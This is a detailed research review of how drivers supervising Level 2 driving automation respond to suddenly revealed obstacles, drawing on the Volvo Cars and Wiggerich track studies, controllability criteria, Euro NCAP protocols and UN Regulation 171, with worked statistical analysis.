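All 76 drivers who could crash received attention reminders, and 21 of them crashed anyway. The reminders may have prevented other crashes, for example among drivers who would otherwise have spent the last seconds looking at something else. The experiments can't show whether they did, because there was no comparable group without reminders. Drivers in Experiment 1 received none, but their car braked by itself.

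The reminders did not make everyone equally attentive either. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) analysed the half hour before the conflict for 54 of the participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they paid little visual attention to the path ahead or took a long time to look up after a reminder. Pipkorn and colleagues add that about 70% of the drivers who crashed had shown low attention in that half hour. The reminders got these less attentive drivers to look at the road, but they were still more likely to hit the object, even though they were looking at it during the conflict.

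This suggests that reminders could also be used to test a driver's engagement. A car with an eye tracker could check the driver's reaction to them many times an hour, long before any emergency. Tivesten and colleagues combined these reactions with measures of gaze in an algorithm that separated crashers from the rest very well, and they propose that a car could respond to a poor result by reducing its assistance or switching it off. The algorithm was built on a few dozen drivers and a single type of emergency, so it needs testing on new drivers before anyone can rely on it. Switching off steering assistance when a driver has just been shown to be inattentive also creates a hazard, so the timing would need care.

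### How firm is the 28%?

Chance alone leaves a wide margin. For a crash rate *p* among *n* drivers, Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula in small samples, gives a 95% interval of

[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

with z = 1.96. For 21 crashes among 76 drivers, it runs from 19% to 39%. In other words, the long-run crash rate in this set-up could be as low as one driver in five or as high as two in five. Pipkorn sometimes speaks of "one third" of the drivers, which lies within this range but rounds the observed figure up.

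Pooling the two experiments is reasonable because the crash rates in their five groups were similar. If every driver had the same 28% risk, a group of 15 would average about four crashes and typically differ from that by one or two. The groups of 15 had three, four, five and four crashes, and the group of 16 had five. These counts don't suggest that the object, the instructions or having hands on the wheel made a large difference, but with so few drivers per group, the experiments could easily have missed a real difference.

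The interval accounts only for chance variation among similar drivers in the same set-up, not for the ways in which these drivers and this set-up were unusual. All 76 participants worked for Volvo Cars, which could have shifted the result in either direction. Employees may trust their company's car more than other people would, or they may be more aware than most people that prototypes have faults. They had also received more explanation than many car buyers get, so untrained customers might do worse in the same situation.

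Drivers may have crashed more often because they trusted the experimenters in the back seat, but the experimenters' presence may also have made them watch the road more closely. A car that needs a correction every few minutes, unlike the test car, might keep its driver more ready to act.

The research came out of a large project that Volvo Cars coordinated. According to Vinnova's *Autonomous Driving Effects on Sustainable Transportation (ADEST)*, the project ran from 2014 to 2019 with SEK 90 million from the Swedish innovation agency, and its aims included trying out self-driving cars with ordinary customers on the Gothenburg ring road. The 2018 paper's six authors all worked for Volvo Cars. They concluded that automation should either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that the driver has to stay active. The first option suited Volvo Cars, which was developing cars that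 would not rely on the driver. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but a weaker reason to doubt the crash counts. Any contact between car and object counted as a crash, which leaves little room for interpretation, and a carmaker gains little by reporting that its own trained staff hit a balloon.

The most serious gap in the three experiments is that nobody drove the same route manually. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to the hazard, under automation than when driving manually, so automation probably had some effect on the track too. The size of that effect depends on how many manual drivers would have hit the same object. If 5% would have, automation would account for most of the crashes, but if 25% would have, it would account for hardly any.

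## Would drivers without automation avoid the same object, and what counts as passing?

In Wiggerich's German track test, three of the 20 drivers who supervised Tesla's Autopilot hit the stationary target, and none of the 19 who drove the same model manually did. The Volvo Cars experiments lacked this comparison, though they used a different track and object.

A crash rate needs to be compared with the rate for drivers without automation because experimenters can make it almost as high or low as they like by changing the distances. Nearly everyone will crash, with or without automation, if their car is half a second from the object when the lead car swerves, and nearly everyone will avoid an object that is in plain view for 20 seconds. Wiggerich assigned participants to the two groups at random, and the groups did not differ significantly in age, gender or annual driving.

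### Slowing down before anything happens

| | Autopilot (20 drivers) | Manual (19 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the target | 3 | 0 |
| Mean minimum TTC | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Minimum TTC below 1 s | 50% | 0% |
| Mean danger rating by the experimenter (0 to 10) | 4.00 | 0.47 |

The manual drivers did well mainly because they acted early. When the target first came into view, they often slowed down and dropped back from the lead car. Some changed lanes before the lead car began to swerve. Dropping back gives a driver more time to see what the lead car will do and does no harm if the problem goes away.

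Most of the Autopilot drivers took no such precaution. According to Wiggerich, they waited for the car to deal with the situation or warn them. Every driver in both groups had their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road during the event, so where they were looking does not explain the difference between the groups.

For a car still travelling at 60 km/h, the minimum TTCs of 3.79 and 1.26 seconds correspond to 63 and 21 metres. An Autopilot driver following one second behind the lead car would have been about 2.2 seconds from the target when the lead car swerved. The average manual driver never came that close, so many manual drivers must have been further back or out of the lane by then.

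Wiggerich suggests a practical reason why the Autopilot drivers stayed close. To drop back with adaptive cruise control on, a driver has to press a button several times and wait, or touch the brake and lose the assistance. Drivers who want to keep using the system, as the experimenter had asked them to do whenever possible, may not think a distant object is worth the trouble. If this is right, part of the delay comes from the controls rather than from the driver's judgement of the danger.

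### How much of the difference comes from the automation?

The difference in collisions could easily be due to chance. Wiggerich reports a *p*-value of .079, the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups had the same underlying risk. That is above the usual significance threshold of .05. It also comes from a chi-squared test, an approximation that is unreliable when expected counts are small. With three crashes in total, the expected count here is about 1.5 per group.

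An exact test counts the possibilities instead. Suppose that three of the 39 people were going to crash whichever way they drove. The probability that random assignment would put all three in the Autopilot group is

20/39 × 19/38 × 18/37 = 0.125

and the probability that it would put all three in the manual group is 0.106. A two-sided test adds the two and gives *p* = .23. For this test to reach the .05 threshold with no crashes among the manual drivers, five of the 20 Autopilot drivers would have had to crash. The study was too small to detect anything but a very large difference in collisions. By Wilson's method, the 95% interval for the crash rate runs from 5% to 36% with Autopilot and from 0% to 17% without it.

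The crashes leave open whether the two groups differ, but the timings can settle it. Mean minimum TTC differs by 2.5 seconds (*p* < .001), and the reported means and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.7 seconds. The groups also differ in the share of drivers who came within one second of the target. If half of one group and nobody in the other did so, the exact test again gives *p* < .001.

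A significant difference between the groups might still not come from supervising itself, because the groups also differed in how closely they followed. The Tesla followed at its shortest setting, which participants could change but none did. The manual drivers were asked to follow as closely as they normally would at that speed, and Wiggerich gives no figure for the gap they chose. At a constant speed, every extra second of following distance adds one second to the TTC at the moment of the swerve. If the manual drivers usually kept two seconds behind and the Tesla one, following distance alone would account for about one of the 2.5 seconds. The extra second would also raise the time left to start braking from about 0.7 to 1.7 seconds, which would greatly help anyone who reacts late.

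Following distance cannot easily explain why so few Autopilot drivers took precautions when they could see the target early. The target was in sight for several seconds before the swerve, and a driver one second behind another car can slow down just as well as a driver two seconds behind. The difference in early precautions is therefore better evidence that automation has an effect than the full 2.5 seconds. A study that set both groups to the same distance just before the target appeared could separate the effect of automation from that of following distance. The distinction may matter less to a buyer, since the car offers the shortest setting and nobody in this group changed it.

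The Tesla's late warning and emergency braking probably made the difference between Autopilot and manual drivers look smaller. They could not prevent a crash on their own, but a warning can prompt a swerve, and braking gives the driver slightly more time to make it. The manual drivers rarely needed this help because they had already acted. Without it, more than three Autopilot drivers might have crashed. This is one reason not to treat the 15% crash rate on the German track as better than the 28% in Gothenburg, where the car gave no such help.

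The manual drivers' success in avoiding collisions in the German test makes it plausible that attentive manual drivers would mostly have avoided the Volvo Cars objects in Gothenburg too. But the speed, the early view and the objects were different there, so only a manual group on that track could have shown it.

### Another car, another result

Wiggerich's *Bewertung der Sicherheit der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion von Level 2 Systemen*, the summary of a German dissertation, describes an earlier run of the same cut-out with 40 participants. Some supervised the Tesla and others a Mercedes. Two Tesla drivers hit the target, and no Mercedes drivers did. The later study repeated the Tesla condition to check whether the result held, and its drivers again reacted late. If half of the 40 earlier participants drove the Tesla, five of 40 Autopilot drivers crashed over the two studies, compared with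 none of the 19 manual drivers. The exact test still gives a *p*-value of about .16, so even the combined counts do not settle whether Autopilot drivers crash more often than manual drivers.

The Mercedes drivers also intervened earlier than the Tesla drivers. Wiggerich attributes this to their experience on the winding circuit, where they had to add their own steering effort more often. Two production cars differ in many other ways, so the track result alone cannot isolate the cause, but a simulator experiment in the same dissertation gives this explanation some support. Wiggerich varied how reliably a simulated system steered while 56 participants supervised it. Drivers whose system dropped out more often, and who therefore had to steer more, later reacted sooner and more safely to a curve and to a stationary obstacle.

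This fits Pipkorn and colleagues' suggestion that a driver may have to do some of the steering to stay involved. It also shows that supervised automation has no single crash rate, even on one track with one target. A comparison with manual driving tests a specific car and software version, in this case the Tesla with its 2021 software.

### Why 20 drivers out of 20?

Wiggerich used a rule from the RESPONSE 3 code of practice to decide whether a car passes. The rule concerns controllability, the industry's term for the ability of ordinary drivers to avoid harm when a system reaches a limit or fails. If 20 out of 20 drivers from a representative sample control a situation at the system's limits, one may conclude that at least 85% of the driver population can do so.

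The code grew out of three European projects that ran from 1998 to 2008, according to the *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (2022) from EUCAR, the carmakers' joint research body. At the time, technical limits and liability worries were delaying early driver assistance systems. Before RESPONSE, manufacturers had no clear targets for how drivers should be able to interact with these systems. Companies commit to the code voluntarily.

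The number 20 follows from a short calculation. Suppose that only 85% of drivers could cope with the situation. The probability that 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed is then

0.85²⁰ = 0.039

or about 4%. If the true share were lower, a perfect result would be less likely still. Twenty successes out of 20 are therefore hard to explain unless more than 85% of drivers can cope, with a risk of error below the customary 5%. Nineteen drivers would just be enough, since 0.85¹⁹ is 0.046, so the manual group in the German study also meets the standard despite being one short.

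The 85% is a minimum that the test can demonstrate for the population of drivers, not a pass mark for the sample. In the Autopilot group, 17 of 20 drivers avoided the target, exactly 85%, but the group still failed because a sample with that success rate could easily come from a population in which only 70% would succeed.

The same calculation for other shares shows how coarse the rule is.

| Share of all drivers who can cope | Probability that 20 of 20 succeed | Drivers needed, all successful, to demonstrate that share |
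|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 19 |
| 90% | 12% | 29 |
| 95% | 36% | 59 |
| 99% | 82% | 299 |

The rule is strict, because a car that 95% of drivers could control would fail nearly two times out of three. It is also lenient, because a pass does not rule out that more than one driver in ten would crash. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often the situation comes up in traffic, which a track test cannot measure. To show with the same confidence that 99% of drivers could control the car, researchers would need to test 299 drivers without a failure.

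### Three criteria and one outlier

Wiggerich combined the RESPONSE 3 rule with two other criteria, and a car had to meet all three:

- Every driver avoids the target.
- The group's mean minimum TTC is above one second.
- The experimenter in the passenger seat rates every driver's reaction below 7 on the danger scale.

The manual group met all three criteria. The Autopilot group failed the first because of the three collisions and the third because the experimenter rated 20% of the drivers' reactions as critical or dangerous. It passed the second with a mean of 1.26 seconds, although half the drivers came within one second of the target.

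The Autopilot group passed only because one driver had a minimum TTC of 6.3 seconds, presumably by acting long before the lead car swerved. The group's 20 values add up to about 25.2 seconds (20 × 1.26). Without this driver, the total is 18.9 seconds and the mean is 0.99 seconds (18.9 ÷ 19), which fails.

More fundamentally, a mean lets a very cautious driver offset a reckless or confused one, even though the first driver's caution doesn't protect the second on the road. The one-second threshold comes from research on near misses and makes physical sense here because a brisk swerve takes about that long. Drivers below it have almost no room for error. Wiggerich proposes requiring the median or the first quartile, instead of the mean, to exceed one second. The first-quartile test would require at least three-quarters of the drivers to stay above the threshold. The Autopilot group would clearly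 fail that test, and the manual group would pass.

The third criterion depends on a trained rater's judgement. A second rater who watched the video largely agreed with the experimenter in the car (a correlation of .71), and higher danger ratings went with lower minimum TTCs (−.57). Wiggerich concludes that the ratings are a valid measure of safety. But the experimenter in the passenger seat could see whether Autopilot was on and whether the car hit the target. The rating adds some information about hesitant or clumsy reactions, but it is not independent evidence that the Autopilot drivers did worse.

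### What Euro NCAP tests instead

Wiggerich developed the procedure for the consumer programmes that rate cars and the authorities that approve them for sale. Euro NCAP, the best-known consumer programme in Europe, awards new cars up to five stars for safety and grades driver assistance separately. Wiggerich objected that in its 2020 grading, experts judged driver engagement from features such as display icons, and nobody had checked how those features affected real drivers.

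The version of July 2026 still works without ordinary drivers. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) awards up to 100 points for driver engagement, in four equal parts:

- *Consumer information*: the system's name, marketing and handbook make clear that it only assists. A name containing "assist" earns ten points, and one containing "auto" or "pilot" earns none.
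- *System status*: the driver can see at all times how much assistance is on, and notices when it drops.
- *Driver monitoring*: the car detects hands off the wheel, long or repeated glances away, and phone use.
- *Driving collaboration*: the driver can steer against the system without much force, and it resumes smoothly afterwards.

For driver monitoring, the manufacturer submits a dossier on what the system detects and how the car responds, and the test laboratory spot-checks the claims. For driving collaboration, the laboratory applies a small steering movement at 72 km/h, as if to avoid a pothole, and measures the force needed. That force matters in a conflict because a driver who has to fight the steering loses time. But the test doesn't measure whether a driver would steer at all.

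The protocol also includes a cut-out, in which the car earns points by handling the revealed obstacle itself. These points are part of the adaptive cruise control assessment and count towards the 100 points for vehicle assistance. Wiggerich, by contrast, used the same manoeuvre because the car could not handle it.

Euro NCAP's balance principle caps a car's score for vehicle assistance at its score for driver engagement. A car with 90 points for assistance and 60 for engagement therefore gets 60. Euro NCAP then adds up to 100 points for safety backup, such as the response to a blocked sensor or an unresponsive driver, and a total of 160 earns the top grade. The principle reflects Bainbridge's irony, that better automation leaves the operator less prepared. Its weakness is that the engagement score measures what the car does to engage drivers, and nobody has to show that the drivers are then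 ready to act.

Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car with assisted driving gets no driver-monitoring points in the main star rating unless it earns at least half of the points for both driver monitoring and driving collaboration. The manufacturer must also show that the monitoring works for people of different ages, heights and skin colours, with glasses and with beards. The assessment therefore considers differences between drivers when the camera has to recognise distraction, but none of the engagement points depends on how drivers respond to an object in their lane. A manufacturer may submit evidence that an additional way of keeping drivers engaged is effective. This could include experiments like Wiggerich's, but Euro NCAP does not require them.

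### What the law asks of carmakers

A Euro NCAP grade is voluntary, but a manufacturer needs type approval to sell a car. The rules for supervised automation are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose original version came into force in September 2024. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a first series of amendments as adopted, with provisions for systems that start manoeuvres themselves or skip some hands-on requests. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent a second series to a vote in June 2026.

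The definitions in the original regulation come close to Wiggerich's question. Controllability is "a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided" in a hazardous condition, which an experiment with drivers can help estimate. An unreasonable risk is an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. So in principle, the regulation also compares the system with manual driving. But because it considers overall risk, a system can do worse in a rare cut-out if it does better elsewhere. The comparison also covers only situations within the system's declared boundaries, and an object that the car cannot detect may lie outside them.

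If a manufacturer declares a limit that the system cannot recognise by itself, as with the garbage bag in Gothenburg, the regulation requires it to document the limit and convince the approval authority that safe operation does not suffer. The authority must also check several scenarios that are critical for the driver's control, such as an "object difficult to detect". Approval also requires physical tests on tracks and public roads to show that the system meets its performance requirements.

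For these scenarios, neither the general specifications nor the audit rules prescribe a sample of ordinary drivers, a comparison group driving manually, or a share of drivers who must succeed, such as 20 out of 20. A manufacturer could present a study like Wiggerich's to support its case, but it could also rely on an analysis of reaction times and on the system's design.

The regulation is much more specific about attention. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must tell drivers to look at the road after they have looked away for at most five seconds, make the warning more insistent within another three, and tell them to take control within five more. UNECE acknowledges that the monitoring behind these warnings relies on physical signs and cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally disengaged. In Wiggerich's test, all 20 Autopilot drivers had their eyes on the road and their hands on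 the wheel during the event, so the rules would not have required a warning for any of them, including the three who crashed.

In January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of the regulation were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question, according to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). The head of the drafting group answered that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome. The drafters do receive research on drivers. A document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* includes results on "vehicle controllability and driver reactiveness" that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre presented in July 2025.

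Wiggerich considers the track procedure practical enough for both ratings and approval, but notes that nobody yet knows how much different systems vary. Making it compulsory would raise other problems. With a pass mark of 20 out of 20, two equally safe cars could easily get different results by luck. A car that recognised the target and braked in time would leave its drivers nothing to do, so the testers would have to find another situation that car couldn't handle and could no longer compare it directly with the rest. A software update could also make the result obsolete within months. Publishing the full distribution of minimum TTCs alongside a manual group's would at least reduce the role of luck, because it uses a measurement from every driver.

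## Which measurements separate seeing a hazard from acting on it?

Minimum time to collision (TTC) shows how close a driver came to hitting the object, but not which step of the response went wrong. A driver who notices the object late and swerves at once can have the same minimum TTC as one who watches it for eight seconds and waits for the car to brake. Crash counts give even less detail, since every driver who hits the object has a minimum TTC of zero. To find the step that failed, researchers have to measure what drivers do before the outcome, and each of the usual measurements covers only part of the sequence from looking to acting.

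| Measurement | Step it observes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Looking | Whether the driver recognised the object or expected the car to brake |
| Surprise reaction | Recognising, if the driver shows it | What the driver decided to do |
| Hands on the wheel | Getting ready to act | Whether the driver intends to steer |
| Start of steering | Acting | Why the driver waited, and how good the swerve was |
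| Start of braking | Acting | Everything about drivers who only steer |
| Minimum TTC | Acting soon enough | Which earlier step caused the delay |
| Crash | The outcome | How close the other drivers came |
| Trust rating | Judging, as the driver remembers it | What the driver believed at the time |
| Interview | Recognising and judging, as remembered | The same, and how long each step took |

None of these measurements directly records the third step, in which drivers judge that they must act themselves. Researchers can only ask drivers about it afterwards or infer it. If a driver has visibly recognised the object and then does nothing for several seconds, the delay probably lies in that judgement. This inference depends on how accurately the recognition and the response were timed.

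### Four moments on the video

Pipkorn and colleagues obtained such times by going through the video of the 76 Volvo Cars drives frame by frame. For each driver they marked up to four moments, which together they call the response process:

- *Surprise reaction*: the first frame in which the driver appears to recognise something unexpected. The sign can be a change of expression, a fixed gaze or a movement, such as stretching the neck to see further down the road.
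- *Hands on the wheel*: the first frame in which at least part of one hand touches the wheel.
- *Steering*: the first frame of a steering manoeuvre, which the coder checked against the car's record of torque on the wheel.
- *Braking*: the moment when the car registered pressure on the brake pedal.

They counted all times back from the moment when the car touched the object or its front drew level with it.

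The surprise reaction is the most useful of the four but also the least certain. A driver may recognise the object seconds before visibly reacting. Because the start of an evasive manoeuvre also counts as a sign of surprise, a driver who shows no earlier sign can get the same time for surprise and steering. The recorded time is therefore a moment by which the driver had probably recognised the object. It can also be too early, because a coder who knows that a bag is coming may mistake an ordinary shift in the seat for a sign of recognition.

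One person coded all the videos, which Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The recordings also showed whether the driver crashed, so knowing the outcome could have biased the coder's earlier judgements. A second coder could check at least the early surprise reactions, using clips that end before the lead car swerves.

If a driver never showed surprise, touched the wheel or steered, Pipkorn and colleagues recorded a time of zero for the missing action, as if the driver had responded at the moment of impact. These zeros would distort an average, but a median remains usable as long as fewer than half the group failed to respond. They compared groups using medians and a rank-based test. Because they tested several related times, they called a difference significant only if its *p*-value was below .01.

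### Earlier surprise, later steering

The two most important responses here, surprise and steering, did not change together. The table gives median times, in seconds before the car reached the object.

| Groups | Surprise reaction | Start of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon car / garbage bag | 8.54 / 6.54 | No significant difference |
| Low trust / high trust | 7.34 / 7.57 | 1.91 / 1.10 |
| Hands free / hands required on the wheel | 7.62 / 7.46 | 1.58 / 1.31 |

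Drivers who met the balloon car showed surprise two seconds sooner than those who met the bag (*p* = .003), but did not steer significantly sooner. At 70 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in two seconds. Drivers who said they had trusted the automation to handle the conflict showed surprise at about the same time as those who had not, but steered 0.8 seconds later (*p* < .001). The hands-on-wheel requirement had no significant effect on either time.

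An advantage of comparing the objects is that the experimenters, not the drivers, decided who met which one. The comparison shows that noticing an object earlier need not lead to earlier steering, but it doesn't show that the drivers misjudged anything after noticing it. The lead car stayed in the lane until it swerved 3.5 seconds before the object, so drivers had little reason to steer out from behind it sooner. The obvious response to seeing the object early was to slow down, as many of Wiggerich's manual drivers did. On the Volvo Cars track, only six of the 76 drivers braked at all, so an analysis that timed only braking would have been limited to those six, all of whom avoided the object.

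The bag's median was 6.54 seconds, when the lead car was hiding the bag and there was nothing new to see. Some drivers may have reacted late to the first view, or hardly anyone may have reacted at that moment. With 30 drivers, the median is halfway between the 15th and 16th values. If 15 drivers reacted to the first view and the other 15 only when the lead car swerved, the median would fall between the two groups. In that case, the object's size mainly changed how many drivers noticed it the first time.

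For trust, the difference of 0.81 seconds in steering corresponds to

0.81 s × 19.4 m/s ≈ 16 m

so the median low-trust driver began to steer 37 metres from the object and the median high-trust driver 21 metres from it. Since a brisk swerve takes about a second, the high-trust driver had almost nothing to spare.

Among drivers who were not already holding the wheel, those with high trust also took hold of it later, a median of 1.23 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 2.40 seconds for those with low trust. The low-trust drivers thus tended to reach for the wheel soon after the object reappeared, when the car was still more than 45 metres away from it. Both groups had shown surprise at about the same time, so the difference seems to have arisen after they recognised the hazard, which is where one would expect trust to matter.

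This result is less clear when the drivers who crashed are considered separately. Of the drivers who avoided the object, 25 had high trust and 26 had low trust. Both groups showed surprise at the same times, and the high-trust drivers took hold of the wheel and steered only slightly later. Most of the 16-metre difference must therefore come from the 21 drivers who crashed, ten of whom never steered and were counted as zeros.

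In Pipkorn and colleagues' comparison of high-trust drivers, the surprise reaction came later in those who crashed than in those who did not (*p* = .028, above their stricter significance threshold). If this difference is real, some of the 21 who crashed were slow to recognise the hazard, as well as wrong to expect the car to deal with it.

### Asking drivers after the event

All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between crashed. If trust and crashing were unrelated, the probability that all 21 would fall into the high-trust group would be about two in a million. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the association, but the order of events might.

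The drivers rated their trust only afterwards, so what happened in the test could have influenced their ratings. Those who hit the balloon car without steering may have explained this by deciding that they had trusted the car, while those who swerved may have concluded that they hadn't trusted it much. A crash could also have lowered ratings, if drivers were reluctant to admit to trust that now looked foolish. Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link as an association, not as proof that trust caused the late responses.

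Among drivers who avoided the object, high trust was associated with only a small delay. These drivers all had the same outcome, so it can't explain differences in their trust ratings. The small delay could mean that the ratings largely reflected whether drivers avoided the object. It could also mean that trust impairs only some drivers' responses, for example because other trusting drivers watch closely enough to notice in time that the car isn't braking. The existing ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

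A rating given before the conflict would avoid hindsight but measure something else. After 25 faultless minutes, a driver can say they trust the car to follow the road without having any view on how it responds to garbage bags. In a simulator, researchers could stop the scene when the object reappears and ask the driver what the car is about to do. This would record the driver's judgement before the outcome, but researchers could no longer observe how an unprepared driver responds, because the question would alert the driver.

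Gustavsson and colleagues interviewed the drivers after the drives. According to Pipkorn and colleagues' summary of those interviews, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, even though the experimenters had told them about its limits. The researchers use the term "automation expectation mismatch" for cases where a driver expects the automation to handle a conflict that it will not handle. Of the drivers who crashed, 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Of those who avoided the object, 85% said they had realised they needed to act, some of them late.

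These answers fit the timings and make it unlikely that simply not seeing the hazard was the main explanation. But they have the same weakness as the ratings. People asked to explain three seconds of their own behaviour may construct a reasonable-sounding account, and "I realised too late" describes almost any crash. Agreement between the interview and the trust rating adds little, because the same person gave both on the same occasion, already knowing the outcome. The video timings are more independent evidence.

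### What the crashers' hands and feet did

The video also shows how far the drivers who crashed got in responding. None braked. Seven (a third) never touched the wheel, and ten (nearly half) never steered, so about three had a hand on the wheel but did not steer. The other 11 steered and still hit the object. Late steering explains many of these 11 crashes, but the timings do not show how well anyone steered. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that timing and quality need not go together, so a driver who starts in time may still turn the wheel too little.

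All seven drivers who never touched the wheel had met the garbage bag, while everyone who met the balloon car had a hand on the wheel by the end. The bag is smaller and looks less dangerous, so the seven may have done nothing because they expected their own car to brake, thought the bag was harmless, or didn't know what it was. The four timestamps don't distinguish between these reasons.

Experiments 2 and 3 had similar crash rates, but almost all the drivers who crashed in Experiment 2 did nothing, whereas most of those in Experiment 3 responded too late or too weakly. Drivers in Experiment 2 had read a two-page manual and seen the car drift out of its lane, while those in Experiment 3 had classroom training. Of the 16 who crashed in Experiment 3, 14 had a hand on the wheel at the end and ten tried to steer. Subtracting these from the totals leaves, among the five who crashed in Experiment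 2, nobody with a hand on the wheel but one who steered. These two results can hardly both be right, so one of the published figures is probably off by one driver, which would not change the overall contrast.

One side of this comparison has only five drivers, so the evidence is weak at best. Part of the contrast arises because half the drivers in Experiment 3 also had to hold the wheel, and half met the balloon car instead of the bag. Still, a safety measure could lead drivers who would otherwise not have responded to respond late, without preventing any crashes. A study that counts only crashes would record no effect, even though the same drivers might have avoided the obstacle with another half second.

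### Were their eyes on the object?

The best-known finding from these experiments is that drivers crashed while looking at the threat. The evidence is a version of percent road centre, which normally measures the share of time a driver spends looking at the path ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues instead calculated the percentage of drivers who were looking ahead at each moment. They counted drivers as looking away if their eyes were closed for more than 150 milliseconds or were moving towards something else.

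This percentage was similar for drivers who crashed and those who didn't from the time the object first came into view. It exceeded 90% for most of the last 13.5 seconds, and 75 of the 76 drivers looked ahead continuously during the last two seconds.

The two-second figure is reliable but covers a late part of the event. To stop before the object at 5.5 m/s², a driver had to start braking at least 1.8 seconds before reaching it. Unbroken attention is certain only from the two-second mark, which left about 0.2 seconds to start braking before swerving became the only way to avoid the object. Whether a driver looked early enough to respond calmly depends on where they looked before those two seconds, especially around the time the lead car swerved.

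For those seconds a group percentage can hide a good deal. Suppose that ten of the 21 crashers each looked away for one of the last five seconds before the object, at different moments. The average share of crashers looking ahead would then be

1 − (10 ÷ 21) × (1 ÷ 5) = 0.90

or just over 90%, although nearly half of them had missed a fifth of the event. A glance at the instrument panel that coincides with the lead car's swerve costs much more than one a second earlier. The question therefore needs a count of glances for each driver, with their timing, alongside the group average.

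"Eyes on the object" fairly describes the final approach, but it is less certain that it describes the whole conflict. It also doesn't show whether the driver registered the object, because an eye tracker records the same fixation either way. The surprise reactions are better evidence of recognition, because a driver who stretches to get a better view has evidently noticed something.

Between 13.5 and 12 seconds before the object, while the crest still hid it, about 70% of the drivers who crashed were looking ahead, compared with about 86% of the others. This difference disappeared once the object came into view. An eye tracker would therefore have been of little use during the emergency for telling which drivers were going to crash, but it might have been more useful during the half hour before.

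### Predicting a crash from the drive before it

Tivesten and colleagues' algorithm uses drivers' behaviour during the uneventful drive to classify them as likely crashers or not. Its three warning signs are low attention to the path ahead, slow reactions to reminders, and a high percent road centre, meaning a gaze that stays concentrated on the middle of the road.

Low attention and a concentrated gaze can both signal risk, although they seem contradictory, if some drivers fail by looking elsewhere and others by staring ahead without scanning mirrors, verges and instruments. A single lower limit on attention would then catch the drivers who look elsewhere but give those who stare ahead a perfect score. Drivers' reactions to reminders add a little behavioural evidence to the gaze data by showing how readily they respond to prompts from the car.

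The algorithm separated crashers from non-crashers very well in its own sample, but its accuracy with other drivers is uncertain. If crashes were as common among its 54 drivers as among all 76, about 15 of the 54 had crashed. Even if the algorithm had identified all 15 and flagged none of the other 39, the 95% Wilson intervals would still allow it to miss up to 20% of crashers and flag up to 9% of non-crashers in the long run.

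Even these limits assume that the researchers fixed the algorithm before looking at the outcomes. Such an algorithm requires choices about which glances to count, over what period and with what cut-off. Researchers who make these choices knowing the outcomes will tend to fit the peculiarities of the 15 people who happened to crash. Repeatedly leaving some drivers out and predicting their outcomes from the rest reduces this problem, but the algorithm still needs to be tested on new drivers whose data were not used to set the cut-offs, preferably on another road and in another car. Data from 54 drivers can suggest the patterns, but the sample is too small to establish an error rate on which a car could act.

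The proportion of flagged drivers who would actually crash also depends on how common crashes are. If an algorithm detected 90% of the drivers who would crash and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about 78% of its flags would be correct on the test track, where 28% of drivers crashed. If only one driver in ten on public roads would crash in such an event, half of its flags would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a reminder, but much less so for switching the assistance off.

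The European Patent Office's *System and method for detecting and/or preventing automation expectation mismatch in vehicle* (2020), a patent application from October 2018, describes a simpler version. The car tracks the driver's gaze, calculates visual attention to the road ahead and compares it with a threshold. If attention falls below the threshold, the car signals a raised risk that the driver expects more of the automation than it can do. The track data give some support for using gaze as a warning sign of this misjudgment, since about 70% of the drivers who crashed had shown low attention during the drive. A minimum-attention threshold alone would give no warning for the other 30%, who had not.

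### First fixation and first manoeuvre

Simulators can time a driver's first look at a hazard and first manoeuvre more exactly, because the software tracks the position of every object. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, the Leeds simulator study that found later first manoeuvres under automation, also measured when drivers first looked at the hazard. Its 48 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and drove through a town at 30 mph, both manually and with hands-off automation, by day and after dark. A fixation counted if it lasted at least a tenth of a second, and a manoeuvre counted once the driver had pressed the brake or turned the wheel beyond a set threshold.

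In three of the events, a pedestrian crossed or an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. The study found no significant difference between manual driving and automation in when drivers first fixated on these hazards, but drivers made their first manoeuvre later with automation in all three events.

| Event | First manoeuvre, manual | First manoeuvre, automation | Extra distance at 30 mph |
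|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the hazard developed | 0.39 s after | 13 m |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 9 m |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 14 m |

The clearest separation came from an event in which a pedestrian walked towards the road from the left and stopped short of the kerb. Drivers with automation looked at the pedestrian sooner than manual drivers did (1.58 versus 2.07 seconds), yet they were less likely to brake or steer. Not responding was harmless because the pedestrian never stepped out, but the drivers could not have known that when they first looked.

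For the hazards that did develop, time to first fixation did not differ significantly between manual driving and automation, but the data don't rule out a difference. When the pedestrian came from the left after dark, the 95% interval runs from about 27% less time in manual driving than in automation to 24% more. On a typical time of 2.3 seconds, that is roughly 0.6 seconds in either direction. Looking later could therefore explain part of the delay of almost a second, though probably not all of it.

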